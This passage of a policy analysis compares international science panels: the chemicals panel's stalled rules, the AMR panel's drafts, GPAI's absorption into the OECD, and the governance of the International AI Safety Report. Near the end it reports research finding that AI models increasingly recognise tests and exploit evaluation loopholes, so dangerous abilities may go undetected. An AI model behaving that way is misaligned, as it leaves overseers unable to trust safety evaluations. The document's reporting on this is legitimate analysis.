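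Álvarez Pérez then moved the work on rules to a less formal technical meeting in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026, with regional consultations the afternoon before. The United Nations (2026) invited only the panel's members and the EU, and asked each to send up to two people who knew about science-policy bodies, institutions or rules of procedure. Campaign groups and scientific societies therefore had no part in discussing the rules, including those on observers.

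The 145 participants came from 90 of the panel's members and the EU, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026). More than a quarter of the members were therefore absent. Cost may have been one reason, since the United Nations offered to pay for at most one representative from each eligible developing country, and only if funds allowed. The meeting was informal, so its results bind no one, and members who missed it may be less willing to accept them.

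On 11 November the interim secretariat published the resulting papers, including an informal paper by the chair and a table comparing the February draft of the rules with the Bangkok version. The secretariat also scheduled an online briefing for 14 December to explain the outcome and present a plan for the second part of the first plenary. That session will start with the same tasks as the first part and, unless members accept a fallback or settle the rules in advance, the same problem.

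The Global Framework on Chemicals needs much the kind of help that governments designed the panel to give. Measuring progress towards the framework's 28 targets was a central task at its first international conference, in November 2026. *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals* (Geneva Environment Network, 2026) explains that many of the proposed indicators depend on data about production, exposure and health that are scarce or that nobody yet collects. The panel, however, has yet to agree even on how to choose its first subjects.

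In February one observer thought that, even if the plenary met every year, the first assessments could "very ambitiously" appear in 2030, eight years after the Environment Assembly's resolution. Some of the scientists and campaigners in Geneva used the stalled week to start organising across their disciplines so that they would be ready once the panel had rules.

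## The antimicrobial resistance panel and its four host organisations

Drug-resistant microbes spread between hospitals, farms and rivers, so no single international organisation covers the whole problem. The WHO deals with human health, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) with crops and livestock, the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) with animal disease, and UNEP with the environment. In the chemicals talks, governments kept the WHO out of the secretariat, but for antimicrobial resistance (AMR) they invited all four organisations to set up a panel together. The panel was due in 2025, but there is no public sign that the four had set it up by late November 2026.

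The four organisations call their partnership the Quadripartite and run a joint secretariat on AMR. Sharing the work has widened its scope. The earlier global action plan on AMR centred on human health, according to a WHO official quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria*, while all four organisations developed the version that governments approved in May 2026. But shared responsibility can also leave nobody in charge, and Down To Earth's opinion article *AMR Awareness Week* says that none of the four has taken the lead and that the WHO has failed to persuade the FAO and WOAH to restrict farmers' use of antibiotics that doctors depend on.

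### From a recommendation to an invitation

In 2019 a group of UN and other agencies reported to the UN Secretary-General on how to organise the response to antimicrobial resistance (AMR). According to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Roadmap for Establishing an Independent Panel for Evidence for Action* (2025), the group recommended three new bodies: a Global Leaders Group, a partnership platform open to companies and campaigners as well as governments, and an independent panel on evidence. The first two now exist. The WHO consulted on terms of reference for the panel in 2020 but gave up when it could not get agreement.

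The UN General Assembly revived the idea in a September 2024 political declaration on AMR, which invited the Quadripartite to establish an independent panel in 2025 after consulting all member states on its composition, mandate, scope and deliverables. The panel was to help states obtain and use scientific evidence from every sector, while "making use of existing resources and avoiding duplication of ongoing efforts". The declaration appears in the South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025), the most detailed public critique of the plans. The South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, but its briefs do not formally represent its members' views.

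The Assembly could only invite the host organisations to set up the panel, because three of them, the WHO, the FAO and WOAH, answer to their own member governments. It referred to existing resources, which made new money for the panel seem unlikely. It also did not specify whether governments would run the panel.

The organisers were still undecided in April 2025, when two national academies held a meeting in Lagos on lessons from earlier panels. The Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's slides for the meeting, *Update from the Quatripartite Organizations* (2025), listed both "intergovernmental" and "independent" among the features of a successful science-policy body. *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on human health* (2025), a paper from the same month, set out four options for placing the panel's executive: inside the Global Leaders Group, inside the joint secretariat, under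 the biennial ministerial conferences on AMR, or on its own. The paper favoured autonomy or, at least, protection from political interference in decisions. The Leaders Group would have been an awkward place for the executive, because the group's purpose is to press for political action and a panel has to be free to report that the evidence for an action is weak.

### Two drafts with different owners

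The Quadripartite published a first design, the "zero draft", in August 2025 and a much altered one in November:

| | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A plenary, with a smaller bureau | An expert committee |
| Experts | Six; the four organisations nominate them and the plenary elects them | Thirty; the secretariat picks the first members and the committee elects later ones |
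| Work programme | The secretariat drafts it and the plenary approves it | The secretariat drafts it and the committee approves it |
| Governments | Regional groups choose the plenary and bureau | Observers, on the same footing as other interested parties |

The August design resembled the IPCC and IPBES, and some scientists disliked it for that reason. The *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* by ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, argues that the General Assembly knew of both panels but chose to ask for a scientifically "independent" one instead. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, published the same objection. It infers a lot from the word "independent". The joint secretariat's own roadmap had given the IPCC as an example of an independent panel, so the word did not rule out a government plenary.

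The objection probably still helped to change the text. The Quadripartite revised the draft after receiving comments and removed the plenary. But the South Centre, which had asked only for a simpler plenary, complained that the Quadripartite never explained why it had removed governments' role in decisions or discussed the drawbacks of doing so.

Removing the plenary gave both the scientists and the host organisations more influence. Under the November draft, the secretariat, which the four organisations provide and UNEP hosts, would choose the first thirty experts. For later vacancies, it would screen the nominees and draw up a shortlist with the committee's chairs, from which the committee would elect members. The secretariat would also write the first version of the work programme. Each of the four organisations would have an "ex officio" seat on the committee, but the draft does not make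 clear whether these members could vote. The South Centre wanted the organisations to be observers instead. It also wanted open nominations from the start, because the first members will shape the panel's early work.

The critics of the August draft had objected to both the agencies' power to nominate members and the governments' power to elect them. The November draft addressed only the second objection. A panel that assesses which measures against AMR are effective will sometimes have to judge programmes that its hosts designed, and those same hosts would have selected its members.

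The panel's work would not need government approval. The committee would send its reports to the General Assembly's high-level meetings on AMR and to the governing bodies of the four organisations. The South Centre considers this an improvement on the August draft and had asked the Quadripartite to define whom the panel answers to. GARDP, a non-profit developer of antibiotics, likewise urges governments in its brief *Why the IPEA matters now* to ensure that the panel's founding documents set out the route for its reports.

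### The launch that became a discussion

The Quadripartite planned to launch the panel on 10 December 2025, during the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi. It accepted governments' comments on the founding document and three sets of rules until 27 November, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Member States Consultation* (2025). That left 13 days to study the replies, settle the text and find thirty experts. The event went ahead, but only as a meeting "to advance discussions on the establishment" of the panel, according to the Joint Secretariat's *Science to inform Transformative Policies*.

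Little has happened in public since. In March 2026 the Quadripartite published a five-page summary of governments' comments. On 2 April the Global Leaders Group on AMR's *Summary note for the Information session* (2026) referred to a "continuing establishment process". The heads of the four organisations met in Lyon a week later, and the WHO took over as chair. The WHO's announcement, *Strengthening One Health through coordinated action on implementation, science, policy and financing* (2026), listed scientific evidence as one of the partnership's four priorities but did not mention the panel. The Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Background and Rationale* gives a new date, saying the panel "will be launched in 2026".

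A ministerial conference planned for the end of June in Abuja, Nigeria, would have been an obvious occasion to launch the panel, but it was postponed. *Abuja meeting postponed* (2026), by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, reported that the reasons were not fully clear. The organisers later rescheduled the conference for 6–8 December. The Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's announcement, *5th Global High-Level Ministerial Conference on Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR)*, describes a draft "Abuja Compact" for ministers to agree but does not mention the panel.

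The panel therefore has no known members, budget or reports. The drafts show what its designers wanted, but there is no evidence yet of how the design works in practice.

### The bodies it could duplicate

The General Assembly told the Quadripartite to avoid duplicating "ongoing efforts" without naming any. The two bodies that grew out of the 2019 report are the easiest to tell apart from a panel because neither exists to assess research. The Quadripartite created the Global Leaders Group on AMR in November 2020 to "accelerate political action on AMR", in the words of the group's call for new members, *Re-advertised* (2026). The partnership platform gathers interested parties, and in September 2025 it ran the consultation on the panel's own zero draft. The South Centre thought putting an expert committee at the centre of the panel made the difference clearer.

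The work of existing scientific advisers is much closer to the panel's. The Quadripartite already has a One Health High-Level Expert Panel, named after the approach that treats the health of people, animals and ecosystems as connected. *Designing an AMR Scientific Panel* (Amuasi, 2025) points out that this panel's terms of reference require it to identify research gaps as well as give advice. The November draft also gives the AMR panel the task of identifying research gaps. The older panel covers every One Health subject, so the new one could go deeper on resistance, but both would be advising the same four organisations on where to direct research.

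The WHO and its partners also have their own technical groups, and together they have written a research agenda on AMR. A question about infections in hospitals could reasonably go to the WHO's advisers or to the panel. The best argument for the panel is that each agency's advisers see mainly their own sector, while governments need to compare measures across sectors. For example, they might want to know whether a given sum would prevent more resistance if spent on hospital hygiene or on vaccinating chickens.

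The South Centre still found it unclear how the panel would differ from existing bodies. The work programme could provide that detail, as it does at IPBES, which asks for a short account of earlier work with each request. The AMR draft lets governments, treaty bodies and UN agencies make requests, and lets researchers, companies and campaign groups send suggestions, but it does not set the criteria for choosing among them. The secretariat would be the first to apply those criteria. Its staff know better than anyone what the four organisations are already doing, but those organisations have a reason to keep the panel away from subjects they regard as theirs.

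### Money, seats and farm trade

The consultations produced a weaker rule on earmarking. The November draft bars donors from tying their money to specific activities unless the expert committee allows it under financial rules that the Quadripartite had not yet published. At the chemicals panel, the plenary of governments decides on such exceptions. The committee's thirty experts are in a poor position to refuse a donor's conditions because they need money for their own work.

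The November draft also weakened the provisions for regional representation. In the August draft, regional groups of governments would have chosen the plenary and bureau. The November draft contains only a commitment to "strive for" a balance of regions, sectors, gender and disciplines among the experts, with attention to regions that AMR affects severely. IPBES and the chemicals panel, by contrast, guarantee each UN region the same number of seats on their expert committees.

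The South Centre also objects that the draft sets aside no money for experts or observers from poorer countries. The committee would meet twice a year, once in person and once online, and could take decisions with a simple majority of members present. Experts who cannot pay for the journey could miss the in-person meeting, where most of the real discussion happens. English would be the only working language. The South Centre proposes travel funding, translation and remote access to every meeting.

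Developing countries have won less on capacity building in this panel than in the other recent ones. The joint secretariat's slides in Lagos listed it among the functions of a successful panel, and the South Centre had asked for it. The November draft gives the panel four functions (assessment, horizon scanning, sharing information and policy support) and mentions capacity building only as a way to help experts take part. Capacity building matters for the science as well as for fairness, because a panel that relies on existing data will know least about countries without a system for monitoring drug resistance, which Down To Earth puts at around 80 per cent of all countries.

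Governments would probably disagree most about trade in farm products, because importing countries would have a reason to refuse meat if the panel found that a common use of antibiotics in livestock was dangerous. It is not established that any government raised this in the consultations, or that it affected the text. The South Centre, whose members include large farm exporters, did not raise the issue. It is not yet known whether any of the comments on the November draft have changed it.

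### Speed against commitment

According to ESCMID and Global Strategy Lab (2025), the structure in the November draft is less complex but engages governments less directly. The UN AI Panel is also made up only of experts, so the same trade-off is relevant to it.

Once the panel exists, it should work faster. Its reports would not need line-by-line approval, which matters because Amuasi wants the panel to use "living" reviews that authors update as new studies appear. Thirty experts would adopt its rules, and they are much less likely than the chemicals panel's governments to get stuck on procedure.

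The AMR panel's expert-only form has not made it quick to found. Governments founded the chemicals panel 39 months after the Environment Assembly's resolution. The AMR panel had still not been founded 26 months after the General Assembly's declaration, although nobody had to negotiate a plenary. The Quadripartite has not explained the delay. Joint hosting is a plausible cause, because four organisations with separate governing bodies have to agree on the text and the money, but there is no direct evidence for it.

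The loss of commitment could be especially serious for antimicrobial resistance. Health ministries may welcome a finding that farms use too many antibiotics, but agriculture ministries would have to act on it. Under the November draft, agriculture ministries would have had no part in commissioning or accepting the report, and they could dismiss it as the opinion of thirty people. A plenary would not guarantee action or money, as the IPCC and IPBES have found, but it would have given those ministries a say.

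If ministers had to respond to each report at their conferences on AMR, governments could recover some of this commitment without editing the reports. ReAct wants those conferences to become a more formal way of holding governments to account (*The Abuja High-Level Ministerial Meeting*). They would first have to be held on schedule more reliably, since the one in Abuja was delayed by more than five months.

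## From the proposed International Panel on AI to the OECD

The first international panel that governments proposed for AI started work only after its founders had changed its name and task. It had a single host, the OECD, unlike the antimicrobial resistance panel, which has four host organisations and has yet to start work. Four years after its launch, the AI panel merged with the OECD's own AI programme.

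### The plan of 2018

In June 2018 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an international study group on AI. They wanted it to become a "global point of reference for understanding and sharing research results", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). That December they announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*.

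The Prime Minister of Canada published the panel's mandate, which was to produce "reports and assessments, at the request of its members". These would cover advances in AI and their effects on economies, human rights, societies and international politics.

The proposed panel was less like the IPCC than the comparison suggests. Its mandate set no timetable for regularly assessing the whole field. Companies and campaign groups were to take part alongside scientists and governments, and the panel's analysis was supposed to "guide AI policy development", which is more than the IPCC is allowed to do. The panel would also follow the AI work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, look for gaps and improve coordination. It was therefore planned from the beginning as partly an assessment body and partly a forum.

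In May 2019 Canada and France published a draft declaration of shared values, including human rights and democracy. By then Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the EU had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only G7 country that had not. The founders planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz later that year, but they delayed it until 2020.

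### The American objection

The Trump administration had argued that too much focus on regulation would hold back American innovation, but it joined the G7's AI group in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, credited a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope. He told the Associated Press that American negotiators had insisted the group would not set standards or make policy (*US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*). He also wanted democracies to agree on principles as a counterweight to China, and he accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards on facial recognition at the UN.

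Kratsios's condition did not rule out an assessment panel, since the IPCC sets no standards and makes no policy either. The United States was probably not solely responsible for the redesign, because Macron had announced much of it in October 2019, seven months before the Americans joined. The panel was now the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), with expert centres in Paris and Montréal and a secretariat at the OECD, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. American pressure may have influenced that plan too, since the talks were already under way, but the public documents do not show who asked for what.

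### Projects instead of assessments

GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the EU. They set out to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied activities, according to the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They created working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the Safety Report, agreed to co-chair the responsible AI group, as Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported.

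GPAI's revised *Terms of Reference* (2022) describe how a project was approved and carried out. A working group proposed it, and a steering committee of six government representatives and six experts combined the proposals into a work plan. A council of all the member governments then approved the plan, by a two-thirds majority if anyone objected. The national centres in Montréal and Paris helped the experts carry out the work, while the OECD secretariat supported the governments' meetings and had no role in technical matters. Governments could comment on a draft report, but the project's lead experts approved the final text and took sole responsibility for it.

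The rules still contained a sentence modelled closely on the IPCC's mandate. GPAI was to assess "the scientific, technical and socio-economic information relevant to understanding AI impacts", along with options for adaptation and mitigation. But the rest of the document gave GPAI little means of doing so, since it did not provide for a comprehensive review of published research, outside reviewers or a summary for governments to approve. The experts' annual report had to cover important trends, but it was mainly a synthesis of the working groups' activities. The working group on jobs, for instance, could fulfil its duties by building a dataset or testing a tool, without assessing the literature as a whole on automation and employment.

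### Sharing a building with the OECD

The OECD was already working on AI. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted its AI principles, and in February 2020 it opened an AI Policy Observatory to collect and share information on national policies. It also had a working party of officials on AI governance and a large network of outside experts.

GPAI and the OECD were supposed to divide the work between science and policy. In 2019 the OECD expected GPAI to bring "long-term reflection from the scientific community" into policy debates, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). The founding statement likewise assigned scientific and technical work to GPAI and policy leadership to the OECD.

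GPAI's 2022 rules separated its work from the OECD's more strictly. GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and putting the OECD's principles into practice, and to stay out of high-level norms and policy. The OECD was to be invited to every working group, partly "to avoid duplication of the OECD's Programme of Work". GPAI's rules could not bind the OECD, so this clause restricted only GPAI, which had less room to work whenever the OECD expanded its own programme.

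By 2024, GPAI had a group on data governance and the OECD's network had one on data and privacy. GPAI's group on responsible AI also had a counterpart in the OECD's network, on risk and accountability. Other groups had no obvious counterpart. The two bodies' audiences overlapped more than their subjects did, because most GPAI members also belonged to the OECD and received advice from both.

### The merger of July 2024

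The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new one that year but failed. The concept note for the merger, which GPAI approved in June 2024, records the failure but gives no reason for it (GPAI, 2024). Members extended the old agreement by six months and asked a small working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting solution.

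The group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The governments' executive council chose the joint body in March 2024. Ministers had two days in late June to object in writing, and silence counted as consent. They announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July.

The joint body kept GPAI's name and combined both organisations' experts in one community. It also kept the ministerial council, but much else changed:

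| | GPAI under its 2022 rules | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by governments | Two-thirds majority if anyone objects | Consensus |
| Experts' role in steering | Half the votes on the steering committee | Seats on a steering group that cannot take decisions |
| Reports | Written and approved by experts | Drafted by the OECD secretariat with experts, approved by governments |
| Secretariat funding | Equal shares, recently €54,000 a member | Mainly the OECD's core budget, plus €20,000 from each member that does not pay into it |

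Since the merger, governments have had to approve GPAI's reports, which they did not have to do before, but no separate group of scientists is responsible for writing them. A single government that dislikes a report can now stop its publication under the GPAI name.

The expert centres survived too, including a third one in Tokyo. Their own countries still fund them, and they have seats on the steering group but only observer status in the plenary, the main working body. They can still run practical projects, the applied work that had set GPAI apart from the OECD, but this work is now optional and sits outside the joint work programme. The projects are branded "affiliated" and get no money from the joint budget, and members have three weeks to comment on each proposal.

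In 2026 GPAI looks much like an OECD programme. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a plenary that meets twice a year and a community of more than 500 experts. Most of the main projects that ministers discussed in New Delhi on 20 February continued OECD work, according to the summary by GPAI (2026). They included the OECD's database of AI policies, new data on computing capacity and investment, and a system for companies to report their compliance with a voluntary G7 code. Ministers also discussed studies of AI agents and of AI in agriculture. Some of this work gives governments useful evidence, and more of it concerns policy than before. But none of the projects listed is a regular assessment of what research shows about AI as a whole.

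Kratsios was in New Delhi that day, leading the American delegation to an AI summit, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Daily Tribune, 2026). The OECD still lists the United States as a GPAI member, although President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC and IPBES the month before the summit. Such a government has little reason to leave an organisation that makes no rules and whose reports any member can block.

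### Who could join

Canada and France had wanted a global body, and GPAI's rules promised particular attention to the priorities of developing countries. Its membership grew mostly among richer ones:

| | Members | Countries outside the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 countries and the EU | India, Singapore |
| July 2024, after the merger | 44 countries | Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia, Singapore |
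| 2026 | 46 countries and the EU | The same six, Malta and Saudi Arabia |

The last column undercounts developing countries because the OECD also has some middle-income members, such as Mexico and Colombia. But Senegal is the only African member.

Applicants at first had to endorse either the OECD's principles or an identical list in GPAI's own rules. This let a country outside the OECD accept the principles without formally endorsing an OECD text, though it had no say in the wording either way. Applicants also had to show that they were promoting responsible AI and that their region had enough experts. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) suggested judging them partly by published ratings of democracy, freedom and AI capability. It asked each applicant for five years of figures on government spending on AI research and, where available, the numbers of AI patents and advanced degrees.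 A country that wanted to join because it had few experts would have struggled to write a strong application.

The 2022 rules were somewhat more favorable to poorer countries. Governments were to allow for differences between regions when judging expertise, and one of the steering committee's six government seats was reserved for an emerging or developing country. On travel, the rules committed members only to "take measures" to help poorer members attend.

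India, as GPAI's chair, hosted both the 2023 summit and the meeting where the merger was announced. At the summit, ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity" and to seek more members from low- and middle-income countries. GPAI recalled both promises in the July 2024 New Delhi declaration that placed it inside the OECD's structure (GPAI, 2024).

India and the other members from outside the OECD did obtain "equal footing". The concept note defines this as no distinction between members in any discussion, decision or activity, and says citizens of every member country were to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. One member, which the note does not name, asked for the clarifications on equal footing and control of the budget. India had an obvious motive, but so did the other five, and there is no direct evidence that the chairmanship made the difference.

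Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024) reported that the merger was partly meant to bring more developing countries into GPAI, and the OECD (2024) said it hoped to welcome them if they committed to its recommendation on AI. The lower fee helped, but new members now need the consent of every existing member instead of two-thirds, and they must adhere to the OECD's recommendation itself. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia, both rich countries, have joined since. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, would have done badly on the democracy ratings of 2021, so the members may have become more flexible about values without reaching the poorer countries they said they wanted. Those countries can help develop a toolkit on AI policy, but they have no vote on the work programme.

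### A weak mandate or a stronger neighbour?

A weak mandate may explain the panel's fate, in the sense that GPAI did not have to produce anything governments would miss. The 2018 text promised assessments only on request, and by 2022 they were one possible output among tools, datasets and recommendations. A government that closed GPAI would have lost some projects, but no report that its officials were waiting for. GPAI's lack of power over policy does not explain its fate, because the IPCC has no such power either and has lasted since 1988.

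The other explanation is that GPAI sat beside a stronger organisation with the same users. The concept note supports this directly, since it justifies the merger as a way to cut costs and duplication and avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". But the note is not a neutral source, because GPAI's secretariat wrote it, at members' request, and the secretariat was housed at the OECD and would have had to move under the rejected option. Still, the fee for members outside the OECD did fall by more than half, and the merged body kept the OECD's kind of policy analysis at its centre, as one would expect if the stronger organisation had prevailed.

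A panel can, however, survive alongside another body that serves the same users. The climate convention's scientific body has never absorbed the IPCC, because it needs the IPCC's reports. GPAI had no comparable report to offer the OECD. GPAI's weak mandate therefore seems to have made it easy to absorb, and the hosting arrangement made the OECD the natural body to do so. The failed talks of 2023 leave some doubt about this, because a dispute over money or control could have produced the same result.

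Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* puts more weight on the founders' control. It argues that because Canada and France ran the centres that organised all the substantive work, other members felt little ownership and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute. The claim about the OECD is hard to reconcile with the 2022 rules, which invited it into every working group. The claim about ownership fits the original design better than the later one, since Japan later opened a centre and the rules came to let other countries support projects through their own institutes. But a lack of ownership would explain why members gave up a separate structure so readily, because most of them had never run any part of it.

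## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began with an assessment and has almost no organisation around it, whereas GPAI had members, fees and working groups but no regular assessment. The report has no member states or plenary, and its first version came out six months after governments agreed that it should be written.

### The mandate from Bletchley Park

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week earlier the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had proposed a global expert panel to report on the state of AI science. He told the summit that the founding of the IPCC had inspired the idea, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

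The mandate is much slighter than the IPCC's. It is a short chair's statement from the summit, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). In it, 29 countries and the EU, including China and the United States, agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and promised to provide the secretariat. The countries would nominate representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel, which the UN and the OECD later joined.

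The statement limited Bengio's team to summarising existing research, without making policy recommendations, and required it to publish before the next summit. It expressed the hope that the report would "inform and complement" work at the UN, the OECD and GPAI, but it included no non-duplication clause and did not require those bodies' agreement.

The statement also does not mention money. It creates no trust fund and asks no other government to contribute, so governments did not have to negotiate a budget or argue over earmarking. This arrangement relies on the UK to supply most of the staff. The 2026 edition lists nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

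### Who writes it and who settles a dispute

The procedure dates from February 2024, when the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for the first report. The chair makes the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

Bengio led a team of more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the writers' affiliations, nearly all of which are institutions in Europe or North America. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. The IPCC has rules to bring authors from developing countries into its chapters, but the 2024 rules for the Safety Report call only for a range of backgrounds "where relevant".

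Outside specialists review the early drafts. The writers then combine the chapters and send the whole draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any large Chinese developer is on the list. About 30 civil society organisations took part, though a few, such as SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ people who wrote the report.

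Like the industry experts on the ozone treaty's technology panel, these companies have inside knowledge and an interest in what the report concludes. The rules call for openness about contributors' interests but, unlike the IPCC's rules, do not require the writers to publish reviewers' comments or their own replies, so readers can't tell what a company asked the writers to change.

Governments' nominees can object to the draft's wording at meetings of the panel, which meets at least twice for each report. For example, a nominee might think a sentence overstates how much AI could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and the secretariat try to find wording that everyone accepts, and if they fail, Bengio decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and a nominee who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

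A government can thus record its disagreement with a sentence but cannot have it removed. At the IPCC, a similar objection can delay approval of a summary until the wording changes. The Safety Report avoids that delay, but governments never commit themselves to its findings. Its disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

The advisory panel makes up for some of this. According to the UK government's July 2025 list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, the nominees are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries. About half of the countries' nominees were officials or worked for public agencies, so some could take the findings straight to a ministry. Others were academics, and Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer.

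Bengio and colleagues now say that the writers, under his leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, which sounds more collegial than the 2024 rules. He still has ultimate responsibility for the report, so he presumably still settles any dispute that nobody else can.

### From the interim report to the second edition

The UK published an interim report on 17 May 2024, days before the next summit in Seoul (Buckley, 2024, *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*). The first full report followed in January 2025. It had 96 expert authors and ran to 298 pages, according to Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*.

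| Edition | Timing | Scope | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Six months after Bletchley | Safety of advanced AI | Bengio's writing group and the advisory panel |
| First full report, January 2025 | Eight months after the interim report | General-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | 96 experts |
| Two "key updates", October and November 2025 | About nine and ten months after the full report | Important recent changes | The report's own team |
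| Second full report, February 2026 | A year after the first | Risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities | More than 100 experts |

According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the team added the updates because it thought the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". The IPCC has had to base its quickest papers on assessments that governments had already approved, but Bengio's team could write about systems that companies had released a few months earlier. Working this quickly lowers the quality of the evidence, since much research on new AI systems appears before peer review. The rules allow the writers to use such work if they judge it to be high quality.

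All three main editions came out shortly before a summit. Governments did not have to agree on the publication dates, as they do for the IPCC's timetable. Climate summits can take decisions under a treaty, but the AI summits have no treaty, so the report's readers have few decisions to make with it. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect the Delhi summit of February 2026 to produce a treaty, though he hoped it would help governments coordinate informally.

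The full reports differ most in scope. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on "emerging risks", such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems. Bengio made the change after what he calls extensive consultation. He explains in the foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN AI Panel. The change also brought the report closer to its original mandate, which was for a narrow review of frontier AI.

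The new boundary is somewhat loose. The second edition still covers AI's effects on labour markets and human autonomy, which may reach well beyond the most capable systems. Its forecasts also draw on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, so the team no longer relies only on existing literature.

### The United States drops out

The United States was on the advisory panel in July 2025 but not in February 2026. The earlier list had 30 countries, and the American nominee was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition names the other 29, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the EU's larger members. It also lists the EU, the OECD and the UN. British and Indian ministers each wrote a foreword.

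When the report was published, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international work in general. The second is plausible, since the order to leave the IPCC had come a month earlier.

The decision harmed the report less than a similar one would harm an intergovernmental panel. The United States had no vote, so it could not have blocked the text if it had stayed. American academics still helped write the report, and the leading American companies still reviewed it. But most of the companies building frontier AI are American, so the US government is best placed to act on the findings, and it no longer backs the report.

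Backing the report also required little of the other governments. They nominated representatives to an advisory panel that gave technical feedback, but they did not endorse the report's conclusions. In July 2025, Australia and the Philippines still had not filled their seats. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later became the country's representative, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

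### The government institutes and their test results

A smaller group of governments at Bletchley also discussed testing AI systems. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, which supported the report, was not in this group.

Several of these governments then set up institutes to study and test advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had one by early 2025. In November 2024 these seven, with Australia, Kenya and South Korea, first met as an international network to work on common testing methods. The network can compare how different teams test the same system, which an assessment of published research cannot do. China was not a founding member of the network, so the Safety Report's panel has been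 more politically varied.

The report's main tie to these institutes is its secretariat. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute help recruit the writers, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the edits. The institute also tests frontier systems, sometimes before companies release them, so it may know of unpublished results.

The writers have no formal right to see those results. The mandate limits them to existing research, and under the rules they should be open about their sources, which would make a confidential test hard to cite. Neither document gives the network a role or requires companies to disclose anything. Someone at the institute or at a company could tell the writers informally that a draft is out of date, but readers could not check the claim.

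The report therefore depends on what companies choose to publish about some of the gravest risks. The 2026 edition reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An outsider would want to know how close the test results were, but a company may have good security reasons to keep the details private.

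Full access would let the writers judge the quality of a test, but they would still have to treat a reassuring result with caution. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out that the UK institute itself has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

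### One host, one chair and thirty countries

The report can be criticized for depending on a single government. The UK commissioned it, provides most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. The secretariat sits in an institute that ministers created without legislation and can redirect the same way. A future minister with other priorities could withdraw the staff without asking the countries on the panel.

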